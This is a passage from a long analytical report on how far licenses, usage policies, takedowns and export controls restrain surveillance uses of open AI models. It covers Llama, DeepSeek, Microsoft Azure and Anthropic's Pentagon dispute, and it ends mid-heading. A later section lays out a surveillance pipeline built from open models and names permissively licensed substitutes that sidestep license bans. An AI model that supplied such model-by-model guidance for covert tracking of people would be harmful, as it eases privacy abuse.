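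Meta's FAQ page is better evidence that companies read the terms. It says that an employee who lives in the European Union but works for a company based elsewhere may use Llama's image-reading models at work, though not for personal projects. It also says that, because the policy bans operating critical infrastructure, an electric company may not use Llama to manage a city's grid, and a registered infrastructure operator under German law may use it only for unrelated work. Meta would have little reason to publish answers this specific unless lawyers were asking. Some of those lawyers presumably told their clients to choose another model, though nobody seems to have counted how many.

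This kind of deterrence is weaker against surveillance than against military use. The later Llama policy hardly restricts monitoring that is legal where a company operates, and a company that monitors illegally already faces penalties much larger than losing its Llama license.

### Peer Review

In February 2025 OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts that it believed originated in China. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) calls the operation "Peer Review" because the users were promoting and reviewing surveillance tools. They wrote in Chinese during mainland business hours, and the pattern of their requests suggested that they were typing by hand. They asked about American think tanks and about politicians in Australia, Cambodia and the United States. They also had ChatGPT translate screenshots of documents, some of which announced protests for Uyghur rights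 in Western cities.

They also had ChatGPT write sales material for a tool they called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. According to that material, the tool collected posts and comments from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit, looked for discussion of Chinese politics, and picked out calls to attend human-rights demonstrations. The users had ChatGPT proofread claims that the findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom.

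The link to Llama comes from another account in the group, which used ChatGPT to debug code that appeared to run the monitoring tool. The model named most often in the code was "llama3.1:8b", deployed through Ollama, a free program that runs open models on the user's own computer. This version of Llama 3.1 has 8 billion parameters and is small enough to run on a good laptop. Ollama can download it with one typed command, without the form on Meta's download page. Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3.1 treats anyone who uses the model as having agreed to the policy, though a court might not accept that.

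OpenAI could not verify the sales descriptions and did not know whether, how or where anyone had deployed the code. It saw no evidence that the tool ran on OpenAI's models. Press coverage often made stronger claims. The title of *Incident 939*, the AI Incident Database's public record of the case, describes the campaign as "used for real-time monitoring" of speech on Western social media. The evidence supports only the conclusion that someone was developing such a tool, intending to use Llama, and was telling prospective customers or superiors that it worked.

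If the tool did what the sales material claimed, it probably broke Llama's ban on espionage. Meta did not say so in the comments Bloomberg reported. *OpenAI bans accounts appearing to work on a surveillance tool*, the Bloomberg article carried by The Star, reports Meta's reply that if its model was involved, it was probably one of many available to the users, including Chinese models. Meta added that Chinese companies were releasing open models as fast as American ones.

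Meta's argument about substitutes has some support. The account that debugged the monitoring code also worked on code, apparently for analyzing malware, that referred to Qwen and a DeepSeek model.

### How the two cases came to light

Meta did not discover either case, and it confirms in its FAQ that it cannot see what people do with the models they download. Reuters and Cheung learned about ChatBIT and the related projects from papers that Chinese researchers had published. OpenAI learned about Peer Review because the programmer, who had a private copy of Llama, used a hosted model for help with the code.

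OpenAI says it has a "unique vantage point" because people who misuse AI often bring it several parts of the same operation. Its October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, counts more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024, although these include scams and propaganda as well as surveillance. Its February 2026 report adds that such operators may use different AI models at different stages of their work. Hosted providers will therefore probably find more partial evidence of tools that run on open weights.

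But they will see only what operators choose to bring them. If the Peer Review programmer had debugged the code with an open model, OpenAI would have had nothing to find. OpenAI banned the users from ChatGPT, but the ban did not affect any copy of Llama they had. The published papers are just as incomplete, since they show only what Chinese researchers were willing to put their names to. A police bureau or intelligence service with a working system has no reason to describe it in a journal.

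The use of open-weight models is hard to track even when investigators have the power to question the companies using them and those companies mostly have nothing to hide. In November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) published an investigation into Chinese AI models, which found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track.

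### Army and police systems after 2024

Meta's public rebuke does not seem to have changed the behavior of the people it was aimed at. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report by the security company Recorded Future, describes a patent application from December 13, 2024, six weeks after Montgomery's statement. The application came from an institute of the Academy of Military Science, and its inventors included Geng Guotong, who co-wrote the ChatBIT paper. It proposes fine-tuning a general model to write Chinese news briefs from English-language websites for intelligence work, and it mentions Llama, BLOOM and several Chinese models. Llama's policy bans military use, while BLOOM's license has no general ban on it, so the army could name BLOOM without an obvious breach.

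Another patent application, which the National University of Defense Technology filed in October 2024, is closer to visual surveillance. It describes an AI agent that handles satellite images in response to user requests, such as for information on reconnaissance targets, and it repeatedly refers to Llama 2 7B and Code Llama 7B. Inventors may never build what they describe in a patent application. Haver also warns that organizations developing or selling these tools have reason to exaggerate how well they work.

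By then Chinese models were replacing Llama. NORINCO's research academy based a military intelligence model on ChatGLM, an open family from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu, and received a patent in May 2025. Haver judges that the army very likely adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly in early 2025. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of army procurement documents from the previous six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek. The platform carrying these documents posts about 25,000 notices a day. According to Reuters, one attraction was independence from American technology, which Beijing calls "algorithmic sovereignty".

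Chinese police are trying DeepSeek too. Cheung and Lau describe projects that build it into video surveillance systems to analyze faces, vehicles and crowds in real time, and others that use it to combine case data and advise officers in the field. DeepSeek's main models at the time, V3 and R1, handled only text, so separate vision software probably did the recognition. Most of these projects were still pilots, and police mainly used DeepSeek for basic tasks such as drafting documents.

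As of early December 2026, none of these uses is publicly known to have led to a license termination, a takedown demand or a lawsuit. Meta could have invoked its license terms against the projects that named Llama. DeepSeek's newer models carry the MIT License, which doesn't restrict use, so DeepSeek would have no license claim against a police bureau that connected one to its cameras.

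## Enforcement by cutting off access: cloud services and download sites

A company that can't or won't sue may still be able to stop serving a customer who breaks its terms, as OpenAI did when it closed the Peer Review accounts. Cutting off access is harder when the customer is a military and the supplier, unlike OpenAI, doesn't see what the customer does.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit comparable to the US National Security Agency, stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank in its own segregated area of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*, trace the arrangement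 to a late 2021 meeting between the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Abraham (2025), in *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, reports that the army used the stored intelligence to plan deadly airstrikes.

Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. According to Arab News' *Israel's Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud*, the unit began storing data there in 2022, so it had apparently been breaking the terms for about three years. Microsoft (2025) had already looked into the Israeli military's use of its products. In May 2025 it reported no evidence of a breach, but admitted that it can't see what customers do with its software on their own servers.

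After the investigation appeared, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to look again. Brad Smith, the company's president, told employees the results on September 25. Smith's *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* says the reviewers never opened the unit's files, because Microsoft promises customers that it won't do so in this type of investigation. They worked from the company's own records, such as financial statements and emails, and found evidence that supported parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defense ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not access.

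The privacy promise explains only part of the failure. The Guardian also found that Microsoft worked with Unit 8200 on the plan to move sensitive intelligence material into Azure, according to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* (2025). Microsoft has denied that Nadella knew what kind of data the unit planned to store. But a supplier can ask an eavesdropping agency why it needs so much storage without reading its files.

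Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, and kept the rest of its business with the ministry. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) contains a letter from several rights groups asking for a much wider suspension.

The cutoff came 50 days after the first report, without a judge's involvement, while the Vizio case has taken years. It still came too late to stop Unit 8200 from moving the recordings. The Guardian's sources said that the unit had moved them out of the Netherlands in early August, soon after the investigation appeared, and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud service. The unit lost a supplier and some time but apparently kept the recorded calls.

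The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which is not a party to the contract, has since complained to Ireland's data protection regulator, which oversees Microsoft because the company has its European headquarters there. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland* reports the allegation that processing the calls "facilitated war crimes". Only Microsoft could enforce its terms of service, but the complaint relies on European privacy law, which protects the people in the recordings.

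### Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to hold a still more powerful customer, the US Defense Department, to a ban on surveillance. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used the company's Claude models since 2024. Since March 2025 it has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through contractors' platforms. Anthropic relaxed its usage policy for this work to allow uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but kept its bans on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

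Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic supplies the model, and the Department or a contractor then runs it on its own systems. Anthropic can't read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores. It therefore knew roughly as much about the Department's daily use of Claude as Meta knows about a stranger's use of a downloaded copy of Llama. Unlike Meta, Anthropic knew who the customer was, had agreed terms with it, and could refuse to supply the next version.

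In fall 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A promise to obey the law already rules out illegal surveillance, so the dispute was over whether a supplier could also ban monitoring that the law allows. The Department did not want a supplier to make that decision.

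On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The government's lawyers later conceded in court that Hegseth's announcement had "absolutely no legal effect", according to the *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. The formal designations followed on March 3 under two statutes.

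The penalty was far larger than any a developer has imposed for misusing a model. Within days, deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars stalled, and more than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them. The company estimated that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

Anthropic sued in two courts, because each statute has its own route for appeals, and got opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism. The statute before her concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic would. She also noted that the Department had kept negotiating after the designation. On March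 4 its chief negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reviewed the other designation, made under a 2018 procurement law with a broader definition of risk. It refused in April to suspend the designation and upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive if it can shape a product to deny the customer some of its functions. Anthropic had shown that it could not interfere with a deployed model, but the majority replied that the Department would need new versions, each of which Anthropic shapes through training. The majority also found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation, and that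 the First Amendment does not protect such a refusal.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deliberate and deceptive subversion, not a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions, and warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same threat.

Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Unless the court rules otherwise, the designation under the 2018 law stands. Lin set aside the other designation, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic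 blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal her ruling.

Neither court held that Anthropic's terms were invalid, and Lin wrote that the Department was free to choose another supplier. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other vendors raised no such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Anthropic could keep Claude out of a program it objected to, at great cost, but could not stop the program. Its case also gives other suppliers a reason to accept "all lawful uses" at the start.

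A government can avoid the negotiation by using open weights, because an agency that downloads a model under Apache 2.0 has no supplier that can refuse its requests. A developer that publishes weights also loses the influence that worried the D.C. Circuit. To keep the next version from an agency, the developer would have to withhold it from everyone or release it only to approved users, as Meta tried to do with the first LLaMA.

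### Meta's takedown notices

The leaked weights of the first LLaMA spread by torrent, a form of file sharing in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so there is no central copy to delete. In March 2023 Meta began sending copyright notices to websites. In response to one, GitHub, the main site for sharing code, took down llama-dl, a short program that downloaded the weights but did not contain them.

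These notices rely on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which protects a website from liability for its users' infringement if it promptly removes material after a proper complaint. Nobody checks first whether the complaint is right, so Meta did not have to prove that copyright covers weights. But the person who posted the material can send a counter-notice, and the site can then restore it after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant goes to court. If that happens, a developer has to defend its doubtful copyright claim in court or let the file return. Meta never got a ruling on whether copyright covers weights. In July 2023 it released Llama 2 for almost anyone to download, which left little reason to pursue copies of the older model.

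Takedown notices would rarely help a developer enforce a surveillance ban, even if copyright did cover weights. They apply to infringing copies on a website. If a license allows people to share a model, the copies on Hugging Face are lawful, and they remain lawful when a police force downloads one and breaks the ban in private. Notices may be most useful against uploaders who have stripped out the restrictions.

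### Removal under a site's own rules

Download sites can also remove a model because they don't want to host it, whatever its copyright status. In June 2022 Hugging Face blocked access to GPT-4chan, a language model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from an extremist message board. People had already downloaded it more than a thousand times.

The largest such removal so far concerned images of real people. Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, had become the main source of small add-on files that teach a general model to draw a particular person. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 downloadable deepfake models, most of them on Civitai, with nearly 15 million downloads since late 2022. Ninety-six percent of the models targeted women. In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people after pressure from its payment processors. Stable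 Diffusion's license, which covers many of the models that these files modify, already forbade uses that harass or defame people, but it had not kept the files off the site.

In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users had saved more than 5,000 of the files by uploading them to Hugging Face, often under names that hid whom they depicted. Volunteers had organized the uploads in an online chat group and built an index so that others could find the files. Hugging Face also had rules against such material, but to enforce them it had to recognize files whose labels no longer identified them.

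### What happens after a removal

Anyone who downloaded a model before its removal can upload it again. A site can block exact duplicates by their fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents. But converting the weights to another format or compressing them changes the fingerprint, and users routinely do both to run models on smaller machines.

Others can keep a model available after its owner takes it down. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 without explaining why, and programs that fetched the model from that page stopped working. Volunteers soon put up a mirror, which the license allowed, and most users only had to change one line of code.

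DeepNude was a program that used a neural network to turn photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Its creator withdrew it in June 2019, days after the press discovered it, and GitHub then deleted copies of its code. In October 2020 the security company Sensity reported that an open-source version appeared to power a bot on the messaging service Telegram. By the end of July 2020, users of the bot and its related channels had publicly shared fake nudes of about 105,000 women. These removals had not prevented large-scale abuse, though Sensity could not tell how much more there would have been without them.

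The study closest to surveillance concerns training data. Two datasets used to build recognition systems went offline in 2019 after criticism over privacy and consent. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M held about 10 million photographs of nearly 100,000 people. DukeMTMC held video from eight cameras on Duke University's campus, in which researchers could follow more than 2,000 people from one camera to another. Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined about a thousand papers that cited these two datasets and a third. They reported in 2021 that researchers had kept using both withdrawn datasets through copies and derived datasets. Face-recognition models trained on MS-Celeb-1M also remained available. The researchers who kept using the data published under their own names and answered to ethics boards, so a secret operator would presumably be even less likely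 to stop.

No comparable study appears to have followed the users of an open-weight model after its removal. Download counts stop when the model's page is taken down, and nobody counts the copies that pass between private computers, so the number of people who gave up when a model became harder to find is unknown. Some probably do, especially if they want a tool that works in a few clicks and don't know where else to look. A jealous partner is more likely to give up than a police technical unit, which needs to find a working copy only once.

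## Open audio-visual models: their licenses and their use in surveillance

A system that identifies and follows people with cameras and microphones usually combines several models, each with a small job, and each may come from a different developer with its own license. The American Civil Liberties Union, or ACLU (2019), described systems in which computers would analyze video as well as record it, and would alert the authorities to people who seemed suspicious or collect details about them for marketing. Open models can now do every step of that work, with varying success, and hardly any of their licenses mention surveillance.

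### From camera feed to written report

Suppose the owner of a shopping center wants to know who visits, where they go and what they say to each other. The software first needs a detector to find the people in the picture and draw a box around each one, many times a second. The best-known open detectors belong to the YOLO family, short for "you only look once" because the model processes the whole image in a single pass. Ultralytics publishes the most popular current versions. Its *License YOLO* offers a choice between the free Affero GPL and a paid license for companies that want to keep their own code private.

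Meta's Segment Anything 3 (SAM 3) outlines everything in a video that matches a short typed phrase, such as "person with a red backpack", and follows each match from frame to frame.

To recognize a face, software turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding. Two photographs of the same person produce similar lists, so the software can compare the list from a camera image with those from stored photographs and report a match when two lists are close enough. Many developers use InsightFace, an open-source project with a package of face models called buffalo_l. According to InsightFace's *Enterprise Face & Person AI*, the code is under the MIT License, but the trained models are limited to non-commercial academic research unless the user buys a license.

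Faces in security footage are often turned away or too small to recognize. Person re-identification models therefore compute an embedding from the whole body, mainly clothing and build, and use it to find the same person on other cameras. This works while people wear the same clothes, such as during one visit to a shopping center. Torchreid and FastReID are two established open toolkits for person re-identification.

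For audio, a diarization model works out who spoke when, and the open project pyannote is a common choice. A speaker-recognition model, such as the widely used one from SpeechBrain, compares each voice with stored samples, much as a face model compares photographs. Meta's SAM family can isolate one sound in a mixed recording in response to a prompt, according to heise online's *Meta SAM 3 and 3D available as open models*. A speech-recognition model then transcribes the words, and OpenAI's Whisper, from 2022, remains a standard choice.

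Where a camera has no microphone, a lip-reading model can try to recover the words from the speaker's mouth. AV-HuBERT, also from Meta, learned to do this from videos with sound. Lip reading is the least dependable step because security footage is much harder to read than the talks researchers use for testing. In earlier research at the University of East Anglia, the main obstacles were low frame rates and small images, according to the trade site SecurityInformed.

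Finally, a general model can condense the matches and transcripts into a report. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni takes video and audio directly, so it can also describe a scene. A text model is enough if the other steps have already produced text. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a project on medical evidence, lists two suitable families, Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 4, as licensed under Apache 2.0.

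| Step | Model | License for the weights | Limit on surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting people | Ultralytics YOLO | Affero GPL, or a paid license | None in the Affero GPL |
| Detecting people | D-FINE | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Finding and following by description | SAM 3 | Meta's SAM License | No surveillance clause; users must obey privacy law and trade controls |
| Recognizing faces | InsightFace buffalo_l | Academic research only, or a paid license | None by name |
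| Recognizing faces | AdaFace | MIT | None |
| Following across cameras | Torchreid | MIT | None |
| Following across cameras | FastReID | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Separating speakers | pyannote 3.1 | MIT | None |
| Recognizing voices | SpeechBrain ECAPA-TDNN | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Transcribing | Whisper | MIT | None in the license |
| Reading lips | AV-HuBERT | Meta's AV-HuBERT license | Very likely a full ban |
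| Summarizing | Qwen3-Omni, Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | None |

### What the restricted licenses restrict

Most of the restrictions in the table protect the developer's business. InsightFace and Ultralytics sell licenses to companies that can't meet the free terms. A vendor of face-recognition cameras could comply with InsightFace's terms by buying a license, and a university might not even need to pay to use the same models to study how to pick protesters out of a crowd.

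The model for the least dependable step has a license that probably bans surveillance. Meta's *AV-HuBERT (Audio-Visual Hidden Unit BERT)* reproduces the opening of that license, which matches the opening of the license Meta wrote in 2022 for its language model OPT-175B. The full OPT-175B license, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *OPT-175B License 2022*, forbids surveillance, research on surveillance and biometric processing, in the same terms as the first LLaMA license. AV-HuBERT also dates from 2022, so its license very likely contains the ban too.

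Three years later Meta published SAM 3, a model that follows people through video, and left that clause out of its license. The *SAM License* (2025) requires users to obey privacy and data-protection law, which already applied to them. It mentions espionage only as an example of the uses that trade controls prohibit. Meta's *DINOv3 License*, for a general vision model, has the same wording. Where tracking visitors is legal, a shopping center could do it without breaching either license. Meta may end the license of a user who breaches it and require them to delete the model, but Meta also states that it processes no information about how people use SAM 3.

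OpenAI restricts Whisper just as loosely. In the model's documentation, it cautions against transcribing people recorded without their consent and acknowledges that cheap transcription could help others build or expand surveillance systems. The model's MIT License contains neither statement. OpenAI could close the account of a customer who used its hosted service to build a prohibited face database, but someone who runs Whisper on secret recordings goes against OpenAI's advice without breaching the license.

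### Replacing a restricted model

The shopping center could comply with every license in the table and still build its system if each restricted model has a permissively licensed substitute of similar quality.

Object detectors are easy to compare because developers publish their scores on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 kinds of object, including people. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model finds more of the objects and draws tighter boxes around them. Ultralytics released YOLO26 in January 2026, and its largest model scores 57.5. D-FINE, which researchers in China published under the Apache 2.0 license in 2024, scores 55.8 when trained on COCO alone and 59.3 when also trained on a second public dataset. An operator could therefore replace YOLO with D-FINE and lose little or no accuracy.

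Face recognition also has a permissively licensed substitute. One common test, IJB-C, uses photographs and video frames of about 3,500 people. The score is the share of pairs of images of the same person that a model recognizes when it is set to mistakenly match one in 10,000 pairs of images of different people. InsightFace reports 97.25% for buffalo_l. AdaFace, a 2022 model whose code and weights carry the MIT License, has a reported score of 97.39% for one version, a negligible difference.

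AdaFace carries a permissive license that its developers may not have the right to grant, because they trained that version on WebFace4M, a set of face photographs whose owners allow only non-commercial research. *Calibrated Evidence Inference* faced the same doubt about medical articles with non-commercial terms. It found the law unsettled, kept the model trained on all the articles private, and released another whose main training used only permissively licensed ones. The doubt about AdaFace's license might lead a careful company to avoid the model, but it concerns the rights of photographers and dataset owners and would not stop someone who was already breaking privacy law.

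Lip-reading systems are usually tested on TED talks, in which speakers are well lit and mostly face the camera. AV-HuBERT's developers reported a best word error rate of 26.9%. Auto-AVSR, a later system from researchers at Imperial College London and Meta, has a word error rate of about 20%. Its code is licensed under Apache 2.0, but its developers warn that the training data's terms may also apply to the trained models.

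SAM 3 is harder to replace. Its two predecessors are licensed under Apache 2.0, but they outline an object only after the user has pointed to it. A user can add Grounding DINO, an Apache-licensed detector that accepts written phrases, but Meta reported at launch that SAM 3 was about twice as accurate as existing systems on Meta's own test of finding things by description. The loss of accuracy would matter to an operator searching hours of footage for a particular bag, but not to one who only wants to follow every person, because ordinary detectors already find people well.

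The other steps need no substitute, since the popular models already have permissive licenses. Embeddings from different face models cannot be compared, so an operator who switched would have to process the stored photographs again and choose a new threshold for a match. If the photographs are still on file, this mostly takes computing time.

### Labels, copies and complaints

Copies of restricted models also circulate with labels that don't match the original terms. The Hugging Face user vumichien, in *AV-HuBERT*, offers the lip-reading weights under an Apache 2.0 label, with no sign of Meta's license. YOLOE, a newer YOLO-style detector, was similarly mislabeled as MIT until merve, a Hugging Face employee, proposed changing the label to the Affero GPL in *Update license*.

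Some uploaders are more careful. *SAM 3 (Segment Anything with Concepts) checkpoint (mirror)* lists the duties of anyone who takes a copy, including following privacy law and not using the model for espionage. Meta requires users to log in and share their contact details before downloading *SAM 3.1*, a later version, and at least one applicant, whose project outlined beds and sofas, had to ask for a second review. But the license allows anyone to pass the model on with a copy of the agreement, as the mirror does with SAM 3, so a person whom Meta turned away can look elsewhere.

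Neither InsightFace nor Ultralytics is publicly known to have taken anyone to court over surveillance. Complaints about Ultralytics' models concern copying and money. In one, a user of the company's forum, alephpi, reported a project that advertised paid access to models derived from Ultralytics' own, and Ultralytics thanked the user. The company holds that the Affero GPL covers trained models as well as code, so a manufacturer that puts YOLO in a camera would have to publish its software or buy a license. As with other copyleft software, an operator who runs YOLO privately has no such duty.

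Both companies could measure their losses by the price of a license, as Artifex did when it sued over Ghostscript. If either sued a surveillance company, it would probably be for unpaid fees, and the defendant could settle by paying and continue its surveillance.

### Companies that heed the terms

Many businesses take these licenses seriously. The chipmaker Qualcomm lists SAM 3 among the models that run on its hardware, but Qualcomm's *Segment-Anything-Model-3* states that licensing restrictions prevent customers from downloading the model directly. They have to produce a copy through the company's service instead.

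Small companies can be cautious too. In *Commercial authorization request for IP-Adapter-FaceID with licensed InsightFace models*, a start-up planning an image-generation service asked for permission before launching. IP-Adapter-FaceID is an add-on that makes an image generator reproduce a particular face. Its code is open source, but its developers limited the trained weights to research because they depend on InsightFace's models. The start-up was also seeking a license from InsightFace. The restriction influenced a company two steps away from InsightFace, with no lawsuit and no obvious threat of one.

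InsightFace's business depends on such customers. It tells procurement and legal teams that the parts companies put into production almost always involve a commercial conversation, and it advertises more than 20 corporate customers on its services page. A buyer with a legal department will ask a supplier to prove its right to use every model in a product, and the supplier will pay for a license or choose a model under Apache 2.0.

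That is good evidence that license terms change what lawful companies do, but it is weak evidence about surveillance, because these terms limit commercial use. A camera maker can comply by replacing InsightFace with a permissively licensed face model and keep selling the same camera.

Companies that deal directly with their customers sometimes set stricter terms. The biometrics company Neurotechnology forbids users of its closed development kit from building face databases without the consent that the law requires, and it restricts live identification in public places for law enforcement. Edge Impulse, a platform for building models that run on small devices, has a *Responsible AI License* that forbids some biometric identification and classes the rest as high-risk. The company also reserves the right to monitor accounts for compliance. A camera maker deterred by these terms could turn to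 the open models in the table, most of which have no such terms.

### Systems built from open models

Vendors seldom disclose which open models their products contain, so there is little public evidence of which models are used in surveillance. The Chinese police projects that used DeepSeek are unusual because procurement documents named the model, though the documents did not name the facial recognition software.

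Frigate, a free program that turns a home computer into a recorder for security cameras, is a better-documented example, though a domestic one. Its documentation lists the models it can use. Users can choose among open detectors, including D-FINE, and turn on face recognition with either of two well-known designs. Recent versions can also transcribe speech with Whisper and send images to a general model for a written description. Everything can run inside the house. Frigate's developers warn that one optional set of detector weights may not be used commercially, but none of the license terms they pass on would bar a landlord from pointing the system at a lodger's door.

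Most people who run Frigate probably want to know who is at their own front door. But the software already combines most of the steps in the shopping center example, and hobbyists can install it in an evening.

### How much vision research ends up in surveillance

*The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) gives a broader measure by tracing computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, from academic papers into patents. It covers more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference, CVPR, between 1990 and 2020, and 23,000 patents found to cite them. *Nature* published the study in June 2025.

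The team read 100 papers and 100 patents closely. According to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, which carries the journal's press release, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people. In the 2023 version, 71% of the papers and 65% of the patents dealt with human bodies or body parts, such as faces. Only one paper and one patent used only non-human data. The rest were vague about their targets.

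For the full collection, the researchers drew up a list of keywords that signaled surveillance. They checked each keyword by reading ten random patents that contained it and dropped misleading ones, such as "store," which usually referred to storing data. They counted a paper as feeding surveillance if at least one patent that cited it contained a keyword on the list. Among papers cited by any patent, the share that fed surveillance rose from 50% in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s. Because patents also cited more papers overall, the number of papers that fed surveillance rose from about 330 to more than 1,800.

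The paper argues that responsibility is not limited to a few institutions. In 74% of institutions and 83% of countries with enough papers to count, most of the papers cited in patents were used in surveillance patents. According to Trinity College Dublin, where co-author Abeba Birhane works, Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT contributed most.

These shares depend heavily on the definition of surveillance. Kalluri and colleagues define it as gathering data that someone can connect to other people, and their categories include homes, offices and roads. One of their examples is a sensor that checks an authorized user's face or fingerprint. By that standard, a car that brakes for pedestrians would probably count too. A paper with many citing patents also has more chances to match a keyword than a paper with one, which would raise the share for influential work. Companies never build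 many of the things they patent.

Castro (2023) made the general form of this objection in *No, AI Is Not a Surveillance Technology*, which appeared before *Nature* published the study and does not mention it. He was answering Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, who had called AI a surveillance technology. Castro argues that broad definitions of the term cover almost any modern device, from televisions to routers, and compares AI to binoculars, which spies and birdwatchers both use.

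A narrower count by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, produced a much smaller number. It covered English-language papers on specific tasks, such as face recognition, person re-identification and crowd counting. Between 2015 and 2019, these made up about 5% to 8% of computer vision papers, depending on the region and year. Researchers at Chinese institutions wrote more than a third of them, which matched their share of computer vision papers overall.

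The two results are more compatible than they seem. CSET counted papers about tasks useful for watching people, while Kalluri and colleagues counted papers cited in patents that the team classed as surveillance. CSET also found that the most common tasks in the field were general-purpose, and a better general-purpose detector helps a surveillance company even if its inventors tested it on animals.

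Developers are most likely to think of banning surveillance in a license when they publish a face-recognition model. A general detector looks harmless, partly because of the field's vocabulary. Kalluri and colleagues found papers that used "object" to cover people as well as things. One, presented as improving object classification, never mentioned humans except in small print in its first figure, which listed "person" among the classes. In 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, Kalluri's co-author Myra Cheng said this habit makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences for people.

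### Joseph Redmon's withdrawal

Birhane suggests that computer vision researchers refuse to work on surveillance. Joseph Redmon, one of the most influential people in the field, had already stopped. He created YOLO with colleagues as a graduate student at the University of Washington and published the first version in 2015. His license was close to the opposite of a behavioral-use clause, since it put the code in the public domain and let people do whatever they wanted with it.

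In 2018 Redmon and Ali Farhadi ended their YOLOv3 paper by asking what people would do with such detectors. They noted sarcastically that the main funders of vision research were the military and technology companies that collect personal data. In February 2020 Redmon wrote on Twitter that he had left the field because the military applications and privacy concerns "eventually became impossible to ignore."

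Two months later another group published YOLOv4, building on Redmon's public code. Ultralytics released YOLOv5 that June. Detectors under the YOLO name have kept improving since, and other researchers have developed competing detectors.

Unlike a license, Redmon's refusal did not depend on courts or on detecting violations, and he never released a fourth version. But he could withhold only his own future work, and several other teams were working on the same problem and could start from his code. Refusal might do more before a method is public, or if the few groups able to build a model all agreed to hold it back. It is too late to try either with person detectors, which are already public.

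## Export controls on model weights

Licenses, usage policies and researchers' refusals leave decisions about a model to its maker. Under export control, the government decides who may receive a product, and violators can go to prison. American officials have used this power to keep advanced chips from China and, in June 2026, to force two of the world's most capable AI models offline. They have far less power over published weights, because the rules generally don't cover software that is already public.

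### How the rules work

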